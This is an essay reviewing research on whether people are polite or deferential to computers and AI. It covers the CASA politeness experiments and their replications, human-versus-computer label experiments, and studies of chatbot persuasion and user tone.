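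Working with an AI is different again, because the user shares in the result. Fernandes and colleagues, in *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (2026), had 246 people use an AI system to solve 20 logical problems from the American law school admission test. The participants scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Those who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately. These overestimates look like the opposite of self-deprecation, but the participants may have thought too highly of the machine rather than of themselves. Someone who accepts most of the machine's answers and believes they are right will also expect a high score.

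## Politeness towards a computer that asks about itself

People who think little of a machine may still be polite to it. In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and other communication researchers at Stanford University began to report experiments in which experienced computer users seemed to treat a computer tactfully. Deutsch and Gerard had doubted that a measuring instrument could put social pressure on anybody, and most people would probably say the same of a desktop computer. Much of the later research on whether people are polite to machines starts from the Stanford experiments.

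### The mayor's question

Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, explain the idea with Ed Koch, a mayor of New York City who liked to ask people, "How am I doing?" A voter he asks in person will probably tell him that he is doing fine. The same voter may tell a newspaper's pollster that evening that he isn't doing well at all. Criticism would have made the mayor lose face only in the first conversation.

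The mayor will probably also hear similar answers from everybody, while the pollster will hear a wide range of opinions. The mayor can increase the pressure by saying he thinks he is doing great, because nobody can then criticise him without also contradicting him.

If people follow the same rule with a computer as with the mayor, they should rate it more kindly and more uniformly when it asks about its own performance than when a second computer asks about it. If they regard the computer purely as a tool, their ratings shouldn't depend on which computer they use to fill in the form.

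### What the Stanford experiments found

Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, ran two studies with 30 participants each. The computer in the first displayed only text. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, later repeated this study from the original scripts and gives the procedure in detail:

1. **Tutoring.** The computer displayed 20 facts about American life, such as the percentage of teenagers who kiss on a first date. After each fact, the participant indicated how much she already knew about it. The experimenter had told her that the computer would use her answers to choose from 1,000 facts, but everyone saw the same 20.
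2. **Testing.** The participant answered 12 multiple-choice questions, supposedly drawn at random from 5,000.
3. **Scoring.** The computer told every participant that 8 of the 12 answers were right. It also commended its own teaching, with lines such as "this computer performed extremely well".
4. **Evaluation.** The participant rated how well 21 adjectives, including "competent", "fair" and "friendly", described the tutoring and the scoring.

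Ten participants entered their ratings on the computer that had taught them, ten used an identical computer elsewhere, and ten used paper. The experimenters meant the computer's self-praise to make the polite answer obvious. Otherwise they made the computer as unlike a person as they could, with no face or voice and no use of the word "I" in its messages.

Participants who stayed at the same computer gave it an average of 5.6 on an index that combined the 21 ratings, compared with 4.5 from those who moved to the other one. Their ratings also varied less. Participants who used paper also gave less favourable and more varied ratings than those who stayed. The two computer groups differed by about one and a half standard deviations, more than twice the largest effect that Reich and Teeny found. In a version with 22 people that Reeves and Nass describe, those who stayed at the same computer rated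 it more favourably on 20 of 22 adjectives.

The second study replaced the text with recorded human speech and gave the other computer a different voice. The results followed the same pattern. According to Reeves and Nass, people were no more polite to a computer with a voice than to one that only displayed text. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people lower themselves most before machines that seem like people, since a voice should make a computer seem more like a person.

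Afterwards, the experimenters explained their prediction to the participants, who all said that they had not changed their ratings to be polite to a computer and never would.

### The theory, and what else might explain the ratings

In *Computers Are Social Actors*, a talk at Stanford, Nass (1992) took early results of this kind to show that even people who know computers well anthropomorphise them, or credit them with human qualities. Nass and Moon later rejected this explanation and attributed the behaviour to habits so well learned that people act on them without thinking.

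According to the Computers Are Social Actors (CASA) theory, computers set off a social script, a routine people have learned for dealing with one another, because they use words, take turns and do jobs that a person would normally do, such as teaching. People follow the script without stopping to consider that a computer can't be hurt. Nass and Moon, quoted in *Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020), describe people as "essentially ignoring the cues that reveal the essential asocial nature of the computer". The theory is meant to apply only when people meet enough social cues and treat the machine as the source of what it displays rather than as a channel, like a telephone.

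Reeves and Nass also make the evolutionary argument that for nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people never needed to check. They conclude that the response is automatic in everyone, including children and technology experts.

The main evidence that people were acting mindlessly is that they denied being polite. This is only weak evidence, because people who hadn't been polite would also deny it, and so would people who had been polite on purpose and felt silly about it. The ratings also have several other explanations.

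**The evidence suggests that participants were not being polite to the programmer.** When Reeves and Nass asked, nobody said that they had considered the programmer. Participants who used two computers also assumed that the same person had programmed both, so they had equal reason to be polite to the programmer at each. *Source orientation in human-computer interaction* (Sundar and Nass, 2000) tested the explanation directly. Everyone had an identical interaction, but some participants believed they were dealing with a computer and others believed they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups would have responded alike if people at a computer were thinking of the programmer all along, but they responded differently. Some people may still have thought briefly of the programmer.

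The participants may have half-believed, while they were typing, that the computer had feelings. They are unlikely to have held this as a considered belief, because Reeves and Nass chose people who used computers every day, many of whom also wrote programs. It is hard to say how half-believing it would differ from following a script without thinking. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, allow for both, and treat mindless and mindful anthropomorphism as complementary.

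None of the participants guessed that the study was about politeness, and each saw only one arrangement, so they had nothing to compare it with. This makes it less likely that they worked out what the study was about and acted to help the experimenters.

A more mundane possibility is that the computer's self-praise had more effect on people who stayed in their seats. They rated the computer right after reading the praise, while the others first stopped, moved and started on something else. To rule this out, the experimenters could have had everyone leave the room before rating, then sent some people back to the first computer and the rest to the second.

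In his review of *The Media Equation*, Paul Dourish raises the broader objection that sociologists have long distrusted laboratory studies of this kind because social behaviour takes place in everyday dealings. This objection applies to the experiments that contradict the theory as well as to those that support it.

### Handhelds, phones and a robot

In 2002, *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply* reported one of the first failures to find politeness towards a computer. In its test, 25 people each performed seven tasks with a handheld computer or a smartphone. They mentioned fewer things they liked and more things they disliked when the device was present, the opposite of what we would expect if they were being polite to it.

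Researchers at the University of Würzburg later adapted the full experiment to smartphones, with 108 volunteers. A phone taught them 20 facts about Canada, tested them and praised itself. The volunteers then rated its teaching on that phone, on a second phone of the same model, or on their own phone. In the comparison closest to the Stanford experiment, people who answered on the phone that had taught them were no kinder than people who answered on the second phone (*p* = 0.82). They were a little over half a standard deviation kinder than people who answered on their own phones.

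The researchers suggested that people rated the other phone lower out of loyalty to their own. Those who felt closer to their own phone did rate the other one lower. But people holding their own phone may simply notice that they prefer it, or feel that their answers are more private. Heyselaar counts this experiment as support for CASA, which seems generous because the most direct comparison found no effect.

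People would presumably be more polite to a robot than to a computer, since a robot can have a face and gestures. In 2017 and 2018, researchers at the Bundeswehr University in Munich had 107 students talk for about a minute and a half with Pepper, a humanoid robot that an operator secretly controlled from another room. Pepper asked about topics such as pets and favourite colours. The students then rated Pepper aloud, speaking to Pepper itself, a smaller robot or a tablet computer.

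On a five-point scale, students gave Pepper an average likability rating of 3.05 when Pepper asked, 2.78 when the smaller robot asked and 3.09 when the tablet asked. Their average ratings for the quality of the conversation were 4.16, 4.13 and 4.36, respectively. Both ratings were slightly higher when the tablet asked than when Pepper did, but none of the differences between Pepper and the other devices was statistically significant. The students reported a stronger sense of being with someone when Pepper asked than when the tablet did, but this did not make their ratings kinder.

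The students also rated how much they had been thinking of "the human behind the machine". The average was 3.3 out of 5, so users may think about the people who build or run a machine more than the Stanford interviews suggested.

### The same experiment, thirty years on

Phones and robots differ from desktop computers in many ways, so failing to reproduce the original result with one of them doesn't show that it was wrong. In 2022, Heyselaar therefore repeated the first Stanford study as closely as possible on a plain desktop computer, without the paper questionnaire. The 132 participants had an average age of 22.7. The figures for the Stanford study are for the 20 people who gave their ratings on a computer.

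| | Same computer | Different computer |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, Stanford | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Average rating, 2022 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Spread of ratings, Stanford | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Spread of ratings, 2022 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The difference had disappeared, and Heyselaar concluded that people no longer treat desktop computers as social actors, though they may still treat newer technology that way.

However, the participants in 2022 may have been polite at both computers. Whichever machine they answered on, they rated the computer about as highly as the supposedly polite group had at Stanford. Heyselaar points out that people now tend to assume that all computers are connected, so they may have thought the first computer would have access to what they typed on the second. A comparison of two computers cannot distinguish people who are polite at both from people who are polite at neither. The paper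 questionnaire would have helped, because people don't expect a computer to read answers written on paper in another room. Heyselaar left it out because people may answer differently on paper for reasons unrelated to politeness. That is a fair concern, but omitting the questionnaire removed the most natural way to check whether participants were polite at both computers.

The simplest interpretation is that participants rated the computer honestly. People who assume that all computers are connected might also assume that the experimenter can read everything, but we have no evidence that this made their ratings kinder.

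A later preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, reports that older adults still showed the effect, particularly those aged 43 to 51, but adults aged 18 to 29 did not. It attributes the difference to young people having grown used to social cues from computers.

If so, familiarity would have to mean growing up with machines that chat, not just years of use, since most people in their late forties have used computers for longer than any 20-year-old has been alive. The students in the Stanford experiments would now be around fifty, so perhaps their generation acquired a habit and kept it. Or perhaps people become politer with age, and today's young adults may show the effect in twenty years. A single comparison of age groups can't show which explanation is right. The theory also gives no reason to expect the effect to be strongest between 43 and 51, so researchers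 should repeat the test with those ages fixed in advance.

### Chance, new machines or new users

There are three main explanations for why the Stanford result has been so hard to repeat. The original effect may have been partly luck, machines may have changed, or their users may have changed.

Luck is a serious possibility because each of the two groups had only ten people. With groups that small, a difference has to reach about 0.94 standard deviations to be significant on the usual two-sided test. If the true difference were 0.5 standard deviations, which is still a respectable effect, a study of this size would miss it more than four times in five. When it did detect the effect, it would overstate it by a factor of nearly two or more.

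Heyselaar recruited enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5. The result is compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.3 in favour of politeness, which is far smaller than the original difference of one and a half. The robot experiment, with 107 participants, was less decisive. Its researchers calculated that they would have needed 222 to have a good chance of detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology. The difference in likability between Pepper and the smaller robot could be anything from zero to large.

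Luck is less convincing as the whole explanation, because the Stanford researchers found the same pattern with text and with voices, and whether the comparison was a second computer or paper. If there was no effect, they were very lucky or had unpublished failures.

Changes in the users are a more plausible explanation than changes in the machines, which don't explain much on their own. The computer in the 2022 experiment displayed essentially the same text as its predecessor, and Pepper had far more social cues than either. In the early 1990s, even experienced users mostly used computers to write documents and e-mail, and a computer that commented on their answers was a novelty. Heyselaar argues that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop once they are used to it. In one study that Heyselaar cites, people who talked with a chatbot over three weeks found it less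 likeable with each conversation.

But novelty doesn't seem to be enough to produce politeness either. Neither the handheld test nor the Munich study found it, though none of the 25 people in the handheld test had used such a device before, and only 5 of the 107 students in Munich had ever taken part in an experiment with a robot. The best guess is that the Stanford studies greatly overestimated a real but modest effect, and that familiarity has since weakened it further, at least among young people.

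### Repairing the theory

The failures count most against the claim that everyone responds this way automatically because of how the human brain evolved. Thirty years is far too short for evolution to have changed that response, but people could unlearn it if it were a habit carried over from dealing with other people.

Gambino and colleagues revise the theory by proposing that people who have spent years with talking devices have developed separate scripts for them, which they follow as mindlessly as the scripts for people. Someone who barks "Lights off" at a kitchen speaker may not be rude by nature, since that is how people talk to speakers. The proposal is sensible but hard to refute, because any behaviour towards a machine could be explained by some script. To test it, researchers would have to specify the script for a particular machine in advance.

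Lombard and Xu instead distinguish between strong and weak social cues. A face, a gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice or a humanlike shape should each be enough to produce a social response, while language alone may not be. This would explain why plain text on a desktop computer gives unreliable results, but not why a voice made no difference at Stanford, or why the students in Munich were no kinder to a robot with a face.

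*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) accepts that the theory has failed for desktop computers but predicts that it will hold for chatbots, which are newer and display richer social cues. *One size fits all?* (2026) is less encouraging. It adapts a task that measures how considerate people are of one another for use with robots. People were less considerate of the robots, even after the researchers had changed the setting and materials to suit robots.

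### Please and thank you

Callers were already saying "please" and "thank you" to automated telephone systems in the early 2000s, and many people now type the same words to chatbots. These words are weaker evidence of politeness towards a machine than a kind rating is, because they take no effort and may be a reflex. Someone who begins every request to a colleague with "please" would have to make an effort to leave it out when addressing a machine.

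People can also be polite to a chatbot because they expect better answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on AI systems that act on a user's behalf, discusses an experiment with tasks in English, Chinese and Japanese. Rude requests tended to get worse answers from a variety of models, but exaggerated politeness did not reliably improve them, and the best level of politeness depended on the language. The survey suggests that the models learned from human writing to associate rudeness with poor cooperation. A user who has noticed that rudeness gets worse answers may write "please" for the same reason she words a search query carefully, without thinking more highly of the chatbot.

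Others may want to stay in practice at being polite, or to set an example to children who can hear them. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (2025) considers the worry that people who insult AI assistants will become ruder to one another, and finds the effect on how people treat each other in real life unclear. Counting the pleases in a chat log therefore reveals little unless researchers also ask users why they wrote them, and the denials at Stanford suggest that users may not always know.

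### What a kind rating leaves open

Even if the Stanford result were entirely right, it wouldn't show that people belittle themselves before computers. Participants rated the computer, not themselves, and a diner who praises the chef's soup isn't calling herself a bad cook. Politeness also doesn't imply that the other party ranks higher, since people are polite to waiters and small children. Power is only one reason to soften a criticism, and the computer had no power over the participants.

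A kind rating is also weak evidence of what a participant believed. If the theory is right, the lower ratings given on the second computer were the honest ones, and participants thought less of the first computer than they told it. Someone who saw only the ratings typed into the first computer would then overestimate how much its users trusted it. A company whose chatbot ends each conversation by asking "How did I do?" could make the same mistake.

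The experiments also didn't measure whether anyone acted on what the computer had taught them. After the ratings, the experimenter could easily test this by offering participants a small bet on whether each of the 20 facts was true, or by letting them choose a different tutor for the next topic. If the people who had stayed at the first computer rated it more kindly but bet no more on its facts, their deference would have been limited to what they said. If they also bet more, politeness might have affected their beliefs, or the computer's praise of itself might have persuaded them.

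## The same partner labelled human or computer

The Stanford politeness experiments compared one computer with another, so they could not show whether people treat a computer as they would treat a person. Testing that requires a human for comparison, but humans also behave differently from machines. If callers apologise more to a receptionist than to a booking program, the reason may be that she is a person, or it may be something she does, such as sighing.

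In a label experiment, every participant talks to the same partner, usually a computer running a fixed script. The experimenter tells some participants, chosen at random, that the partner is a person and tells the rest that it is a computer. Reich and Teeny's tests did the same with the labels on jokes and poems. Because the partner is the same for everyone, a sigh from a human partner can't explain a difference between the two groups' behaviour. Any difference comes from what participants believe about the partner.

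Labelling the same machine "human" for some participants and "computer" for others comes close to directly testing the claim that people lower themselves before machines they believe are people. Participants who believe the "human" label think the machine is a person, while the others know it is a machine. The strongest form of the Computers Are Social Actors theory predicts that both groups will behave alike.

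The design has two drawbacks. A partner that could respond freely would answer a chatty participant differently from a curt one, so after a few exchanges the two groups would no longer be talking to the same partner. Researchers therefore rely on scripts and recordings, which make the conversation stilted. The label also changes several beliefs at once, so an experiment can show that these beliefs matter without showing which ones do. For example, a woman who thinks she is writing to a student next door may assume that he has feelings, will remember what she wrote, might meet her in the corridor afterwards, and knows what it is like to be thirsty.

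### Stranded in the desert

Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, ran an experiment of this kind with 130 students. They used the desert survival problem, in which people imagine that a plane crash has stranded them in a desert and rank twelve salvaged items, such as a flashlight, a mirror and a litre of water, by their importance for staying alive. It went as follows:

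1. **First ranking.** The students came in pairs of strangers of the same sex. They sat back to back and each ranked the items alone.
2. **Label.** The experimenter told them that they would now discuss their rankings over a network, either with "a computer program" or with "each other". The two groups received the same treatment in every other respect. Each student then went to a separate room.
3. **Discussion.** The screen showed the partner's supposed ranking, which the program had made by rearranging the student's own. For each item, the student typed a comment, waited, and received a reply. The program chose the reply from a table according to whether the "partner" had ranked the item higher or lower.
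4. **Second ranking.** The students ranked the items again and filled in a questionnaire about the partner.

Shechtman and Horowitz also varied the students' assertiveness, choosing some who had rated themselves as clearly more assertive than average and some as clearly less. They wrote the replies in two styles with the same content, one bossy ("Put it higher") and one hesitant ("Do you think the flashlight should maybe be rated higher?").

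Two coders read the transcripts without knowing which label each student had been given, and guessed whether the student was addressing a person or a program. They were right 78.7% of the time. They then listed the kinds of remark they thought had revealed the label, and counted those remarks in the transcripts.

| Type of statement | What the coders counted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting | Compliments, agreement, references to the partner, self-disclosure | "What do you think?" |
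| Influencing | Advice, commands | "Rate it a little higher." |
| Yielding | Taking advice, questions that defer to the partner | "I should have put it a little higher, I know." |
| Hostile | Annoyance, sarcasm, negative feedback | "You're wrong." |

Students who thought they were writing to a person made 11.9 of these statements on average, compared with 2.8 for students who thought they were writing to a program. The first group also wrote longer comments (34.9 words against 27.9) and spent more time on each one (89 seconds against 72). The extra length explains little of the difference in statements, because over twelve comments students still made about 2.8 statements per hundred words to the "person" and 0.8 to the "program".

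The result has two weaknesses. The minor one is that Shechtman and Horowitz dropped ten students from the "human" group who suspected they were not talking to a person, but only two from the "computer" group who had the opposite suspicion. This left a slightly more trusting selection of students in the "human" group. But even if all ten had stayed in and made no such statements, the "human" average would still have been above ten, since each group had about 65 students.

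The choice of categories matters more, because the coders picked types of remark that seemed to distinguish the two groups and then counted them in the same transcripts. Measures chosen this way tend to exaggerate differences, so the fourfold gap probably overestimates how much more sociable people generally are towards a person than towards a computer. The difference in comment length, a little over half a standard deviation, doesn't have this problem.

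### Yielding and pushing back

The experiment seems to support the claim about deference. Students made significantly more yielding statements when they believed their partner was a person, even though they rated the "person" and the "program" as equally expert in the task. A belief that the person knew more therefore apparently doesn't explain the difference. In Deutsch and Gerard's terms, the influence looks normative rather than informational.

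The "human" label made the conversation livelier overall. Students took more advice, but they also made more influencing statements, which doesn't fit deference, since someone who places herself below her partner should give less advice. They also paid more compliments and may have been somewhat ruder, though the difference in hostile statements fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.065).

The differences between students support the same conclusion. Assertive students made more yielding statements than unassertive students did, though only when they believed the partner was a person. If these statements expressed a sense of lower standing, unassertive students should have made more of them. Shechtman and Horowitz suggest that assertive students were using every means they had to influence the partner, including flattery and concessions. A student might, for example, concede a point about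 the compass to get her way about the water.

Students didn't yield more to a bossy partner either. They gave more advice and orders in return, but again only if they thought the partner was a person. When an assertive student met a bossy "person", they quarrelled, with an average of nearly three hostile statements, compared with fewer than one in most other combinations. Assertive students stayed calm when the same bossy lines came from a "program".

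Some of the questions counted as yielding may not have been deferential. The category includes questions such as "How cold does this desert get at night?", which a person could ask without feeling inferior. Students in the early 2000s had good reason to doubt that a program could answer such questions, which may explain why the "program" received fewer of them.

Self-deprecation is even harder to measure from these figures because the coders didn't count it separately. When one student wrote, "So I'm pretty much an idiot," they coded it as self-disclosure, in the same category as "I'm a vegetarian", and therefore as a way of connecting with the partner. Another student claimed not to know what the salt tablets were for and added, "maybe you can enlighten me". The coders classed this as sarcasm, probably correctly, though taken literally it is both self-deprecating and deferential. We therefore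 know that students made more of the kind of remark that includes self-deprecation, but not whether self-deprecation itself was more frequent.

Shechtman and Horowitz collected the students' second rankings but report no result for them. These rankings could also have shown whether students acted on what the partner told them. Suppose a student first ranks the flashlight sixth and the partner ranks it second. If she then ranks it fourth, she has moved halfway towards the partner. If she writes that she is "willing to be swayed" but leaves it sixth, she has deferred only in words. Averaging these movements over the twelve items and comparing the two groups would show whether people give more weight to advice when they think it comes from a person.

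Shechtman and Horowitz offer a possible explanation for the label's effect, but their experiment cannot confirm it. People may make sociable remarks to anything that talks, out of habit, because such remarks come with using language, or because they are playing along. Any of these could account for the 2.8 statements that students addressed to a partner labelled a computer. The nine or so additional statements they addressed to a partner labelled human may have come from a wish to build a relationship, which people have only when they think there is somebody to have it with.

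### Smiling at a loudspeaker

The supposed person in the desert experiment was a fellow student with no power over the participants. Brown and Levinson's formula predicts more deference when the hearer has power over the speaker, as a job interviewer does. Aharoni and Fridlund set up their mock job interviews with this kind of inequality in mind.

All 40 students heard the same recorded voice, which the researchers had filtered so that it could pass for a man's or a computer's. Students in the "human" group were told that a slow internet connection had distorted the voice, and students in the "computer" group were told that speech software had generated it. The recording contained ten questions, and students had 45 seconds to answer each one while a hidden camera filmed them. Two judges who did not know which group each student was in then noted which behaviours occurred during each question.

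Students smiled during 13.2% of the questions when they thought the interviewer was human and during 8.4% when they thought it was a computer. They also added something after they had clearly stopped answering during 47.2% of the questions from the "human" and 28.0% of those from the "computer". But they did not rate the "human" as more competent, likeable or sociable. Under either label, students who had got the job rated the interviewer more favourably than those who had not.

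Aharoni and Fridlund interpret this as impression management, in which a person "defers to and attempts to engage and appease others". The students do seem to have been engaging with the supposed human, but deference is much harder to see in what they did.

Aharoni and Fridlund analysed only two of the seven behaviours the judges started with, smiles and silence-filling. Frowns, looks of disgust, fidgeting and signs of politeness were too unevenly distributed for the planned method, and the two judges barely agreed about who was embarrassed. The excluded behaviours therefore included politeness and embarrassment, the two closest to deference. Aharoni and Fridlund also left out eight exploratory behaviours because of low statistical power. When researchers calculate power from the results themselves, low power usually just means that there was no significant difference. This leaves positive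 results for two of fifteen behaviours, although the one for silence-filling is fairly strong (*p* < 0.01).

Neither of the two is a measure of yielding. A student who starts talking again after finishing her answer may be apologising for it, but in a job interview she is at least as likely to be adding another achievement, which would be the opposite of self-deprecation. The recordings could have shown which it was if somebody had classified what the students said in those extra seconds.

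As far as the students knew, the interviewer could only hear them, so smiling was an odd way to make a good impression. Aharoni and Fridlund compare it to smiling on the telephone. The comparison is apt, but it suggests that the students smiled out of conversational habit rather than to impress the interviewer, since people gain nothing from smiling at someone who can't see them.

Many students also doubted the label. On a scale from 0 for disbelief to 1 for belief, the "computer" group averaged 0.90 and the "human" group 0.35. The spread of the answers fits every student choosing either 0 or 1, which would mean that only 7 of the 20 students in the "human" group believed they had spoken to a human. Such widespread doubt would normally shrink the difference between the groups, so the true effect of believing in a human interviewer may be larger than the measured difference. It is also possible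 that students began to doubt only when the questionnaire raised the subject, or that the mere chance of a human listener was enough to produce the effect. Someone unsure whether a person is listening loses nothing by being pleasant and avoids the risk of being rude to them.

### Longer answers and borrowed words

Language models converse far better than the crude partners in both experiments, which could make the label matter less. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, tested this in 2024 with students in Germany. The students exchanged answers to eight personal questions, such as what they valued most in a friendship, with a partner whose answers the researchers had prepared. Some answers came from real students and others from PaLM 2, a Google language model asked to write as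 six invented students. The researchers labelled the partner as human or as AI regardless of who had written the answers, so some students thought a real person's answers came from an AI.

The 334 students wrote an average of 198 words when they believed their partner was human and 182 when they believed it was an AI. They also felt less close to the partner when it was labelled an AI (3.72 versus 4.17 on a nine-point scale), but they revealed about as much about themselves under either label.

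The effect on length is in the same direction as in the desert experiment but about half the size, at a quarter of a standard deviation. The tasks were too different to conclude that the label's effect has halved since 2003. Writing about a treasured memory may hold people's interest whoever is reading, whereas arguing with a program about salt tablets probably doesn't. The researchers take the shorter answers as a sign of lower motivation, which is a more modest conclusion than deference and fits the evidence better.

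People can also give way in conversation by adopting their partner's words. Someone who calls a thing a "couch" may switch to "sofa" because her partner does. *How social opinion influences syntactic processing* describes an experiment by Bergmann and colleagues in which people heard a partner they couldn't see. They copied the partner's language more when they believed it was a computer program than a human in another room. When the researchers added a video of the partner, the label made no difference. But earlier studies cited in *In dialogue with an avatar* found that people copied a human-like computer less than they copied a human.

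Even the extra copying is poor evidence that people look up to computers. If a user doubts that a program will recognise the word "sofa", it is safest to repeat the word the program has just used. She would then be adapting to the machine because she thinks it is limited, much as people speak slowly to a foreigner.

People have less reason to take this precaution with newer models, and the difference seems to have disappeared. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) compares conversations in eight languages and finds that people adapt their wording to language models at about the same rate as to other people. It suggests that this copying is largely unconscious and happens as usual once a machine is fluent enough. The study did not vary the label on the same partner, so it does not isolate the effect of what people believe about their partner. Its result fits CASA better than that of the desert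 experiment, perhaps because people have less control over which small words they pick up from a partner than over whether they give a compliment.

### Whether the label changes who people believe

People may write more warmly to a partner they think is human without being more willing to believe what that partner says. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) studied belief directly in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory or another ill-founded belief with a language model, which argued against it using facts and evidence. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI tool, and others thought they were talking to a human expert. The researchers also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like tone.

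The participants became less confident in their beliefs, and Boissin and colleagues found no significant difference between the labels or the tones. This is a demanding test of deference because the "human" was an expert, to whom people might be expected to defer more than to a fellow student. If even an expert label adds little to a good argument, mistaking a machine for a person may do little to make people over-trust it. But the model gave sound evidence, and a human label could still matter when the argument is weak and people have little to go on except who is making it.

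A machine label may also make a partner less persuasive. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots reduce these beliefs "not because of but despite being perceived as AI". This too is the opposite of what we would expect if people regarded machines as their betters.

Few label experiments record what people go on to do. Kleinert and colleagues had planned to measure trust with a game where students could entrust real money to their partner, but nearly half of them handed over the maximum, which left too little variation to analyse. *The impact of perceived human and computer interaction on collaborative learning* (Crompton, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which older adults followed spoken descriptions to place cards on a grid. When they believed that a computer was directing them,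 the participants were less accurate, changed their answers more often between rounds and remembered less an hour later. They may have paid less attention to a machine, or the "computer" may have been harder to follow because it spoke with a synthetic voice, while the "human" spoke with a natural one.

The broadest evidence on how people act comes from *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis that pools 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024. In these studies, people dealt with a human or a machine that performed equally well. The table gives some of the average differences, in standard deviations. A negative figure means that the machine received less.

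| Response to the partner | Studies | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | 9 | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Perceived competence | 23 | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Perceived likeability | 28 | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Trust that people report | 25 | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Trust that people show in action | 18 | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
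| Social alignment, including taking advice | 22 | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 |

On average, people thought less of the machine and were less generous to it, but relied on it just as much. Equal reliance is roughly sensible, because the partners performed equally well. People may still rely too much on both, but these results don't suggest that they rely more on a partner they believe is human.

In the last row, "social alignment" combines taking advice with moving in time with a partner and choosing how close to stand, so an average of zero could hide a real difference in advice-taking alone. Some of the pooled studies also varied more than the label, because Zhou and colleagues allowed the partner's voice and appearance to differ.

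In the studies where the human and the machine looked different, the machine scored 0.54 standard deviations lower on likeability and 0.61 lower on competence. Where they looked the same, the gaps were 0.06 and 0.17, and neither was statistically significant. Much of the human advantage in ratings therefore seems to come from looking human rather than from being labelled human. This fits the two older experiments, in which identical partners were rated similarly for expertise whatever their label.

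An earlier meta-analysis that Zhou and colleagues discuss concluded more simply that figures on a screen have more social influence when people think a human controls them. But it combined feelings, ratings, task performance and bodily reactions into a single measure of "influence". If people share less money with a machine but take its advice just as often, such a measure gives a result in between, which describes neither behaviour accurately. In marketing, *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) also found a split between attitude and use across 327 studies. Customers may be sceptical of robots, chatbots and algorithms, but they value how well these perform.

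Zhou and colleagues had enough studies in their meta-analysis to average 23 kinds of response, but self-deprecation was not one of them. They also recorded whether the partners had equal power and found no reliable effect of this on any of the results, though they may have had too few studies to detect one. No study of generative AI met their criteria, so their averages describe how people treated earlier machines.

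### Mistaken for a person, or known to be a machine

In 2003, researchers had to deceive people to make them take a machine for a person. Now it can happen with very little effort. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people played a game in which they exchanged short descriptions with a partner. When the partner was GPT-5 with its ordinary instructions, 12% thought it was human. When GPT-5 was told to be brief and to describe things by analogy, 59% did, compared with 84% of those whose partner really was human. In *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025), fewer than 30% of learners correctly identified an AI that had joined their group unannounced.

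If the label experiments are a guide, people in this position will write at greater length and put more effort into the relationship. They will thank the machine and concede points to it, but also lecture it and lose their temper. They may well make more self-deprecating remarks, since people do that in friendly conversation, though no label experiment has counted them. There is little reason to expect them to believe the machine more, since the label made no significant difference to the 955 participants in the experiment by Boissin and colleagues.

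Customer service can fall between the two, because a customer may know that she is writing to a chatbot and that an employee may step in. In *More Than a Bot?*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a company tells customers that employees may step in. According to Goethe University Frankfurt's *AI and employees in tandem*, customers who know this write longer and more complex sentences instead of keywords, because they are more concerned about making a good impression. The chatbot can then interpret fewer of their requests and passes more of them to employees.

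This is the clearest evidence that impression management causes the difference, since it traces the change in style to customers' concern about how they come across. It also suggests that customers wanted to impress the employees, because the chatbot was the same whether or not customers knew employees were involved. So someone who writes apologetically to a machine may be thinking of whoever might read the transcript. However, writing in full sentences is closer to making oneself presentable than to self-deprecation.

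Most people take less trouble to be polite when they know they are dealing only with a machine. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared messages that real customers sent to human agents and to chatbots. A language model rated the messages to humans 14.5% more polite or formal and 5.3% more grammatical, but no more informative or clear. The customers were not assigned at random, and the two groups may have had different problems, so some of the gap may have other causes. But the pattern is what we would expect if people are less courteous to chatbots while giving them the same information.

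Openly deferential language is rarer still. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorts 250,000 conversations with AI by the user's tone. It classes 81.5% as blunt, 11.6% as neutral, 5.6% as polite and 0.9% as rude. Only 0.4% are deferential, meaning the user is so apologetic or hesitant that they "subordinate their own authority" to the AI's. Because each conversation receives a single label, the 0.4% would not include a user who wrote "sorry, stupid question" once and was brisk for the rest of an hour. The figures also don't measure whether users check the AI's answers.

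## What people admit or play up when a machine interviews them

The label experiments mostly recorded how people talk to a partner, such as how much they write and whether they give compliments. They provide much less evidence about how people describe themselves. Survey researchers and doctors have studied that for longer, because they need to know about things people often hide, such as how much they drink or whether they have thought of suicide. People tend to describe themselves more favourably to a human interviewer than to a machine, which is the opposite of what they would do if they lowered themselves before anyone they took for a person.

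### Answering so as to look good

Social desirability is the tendency to answer questions in a way that makes one look good. *Measuring Social Desirability in Collectivist Countries* quotes a definition in which people deny undesirable traits and "admit to socially desirable ones". For example, someone might conceal their cocaine use, or say they voted when they stayed at home.

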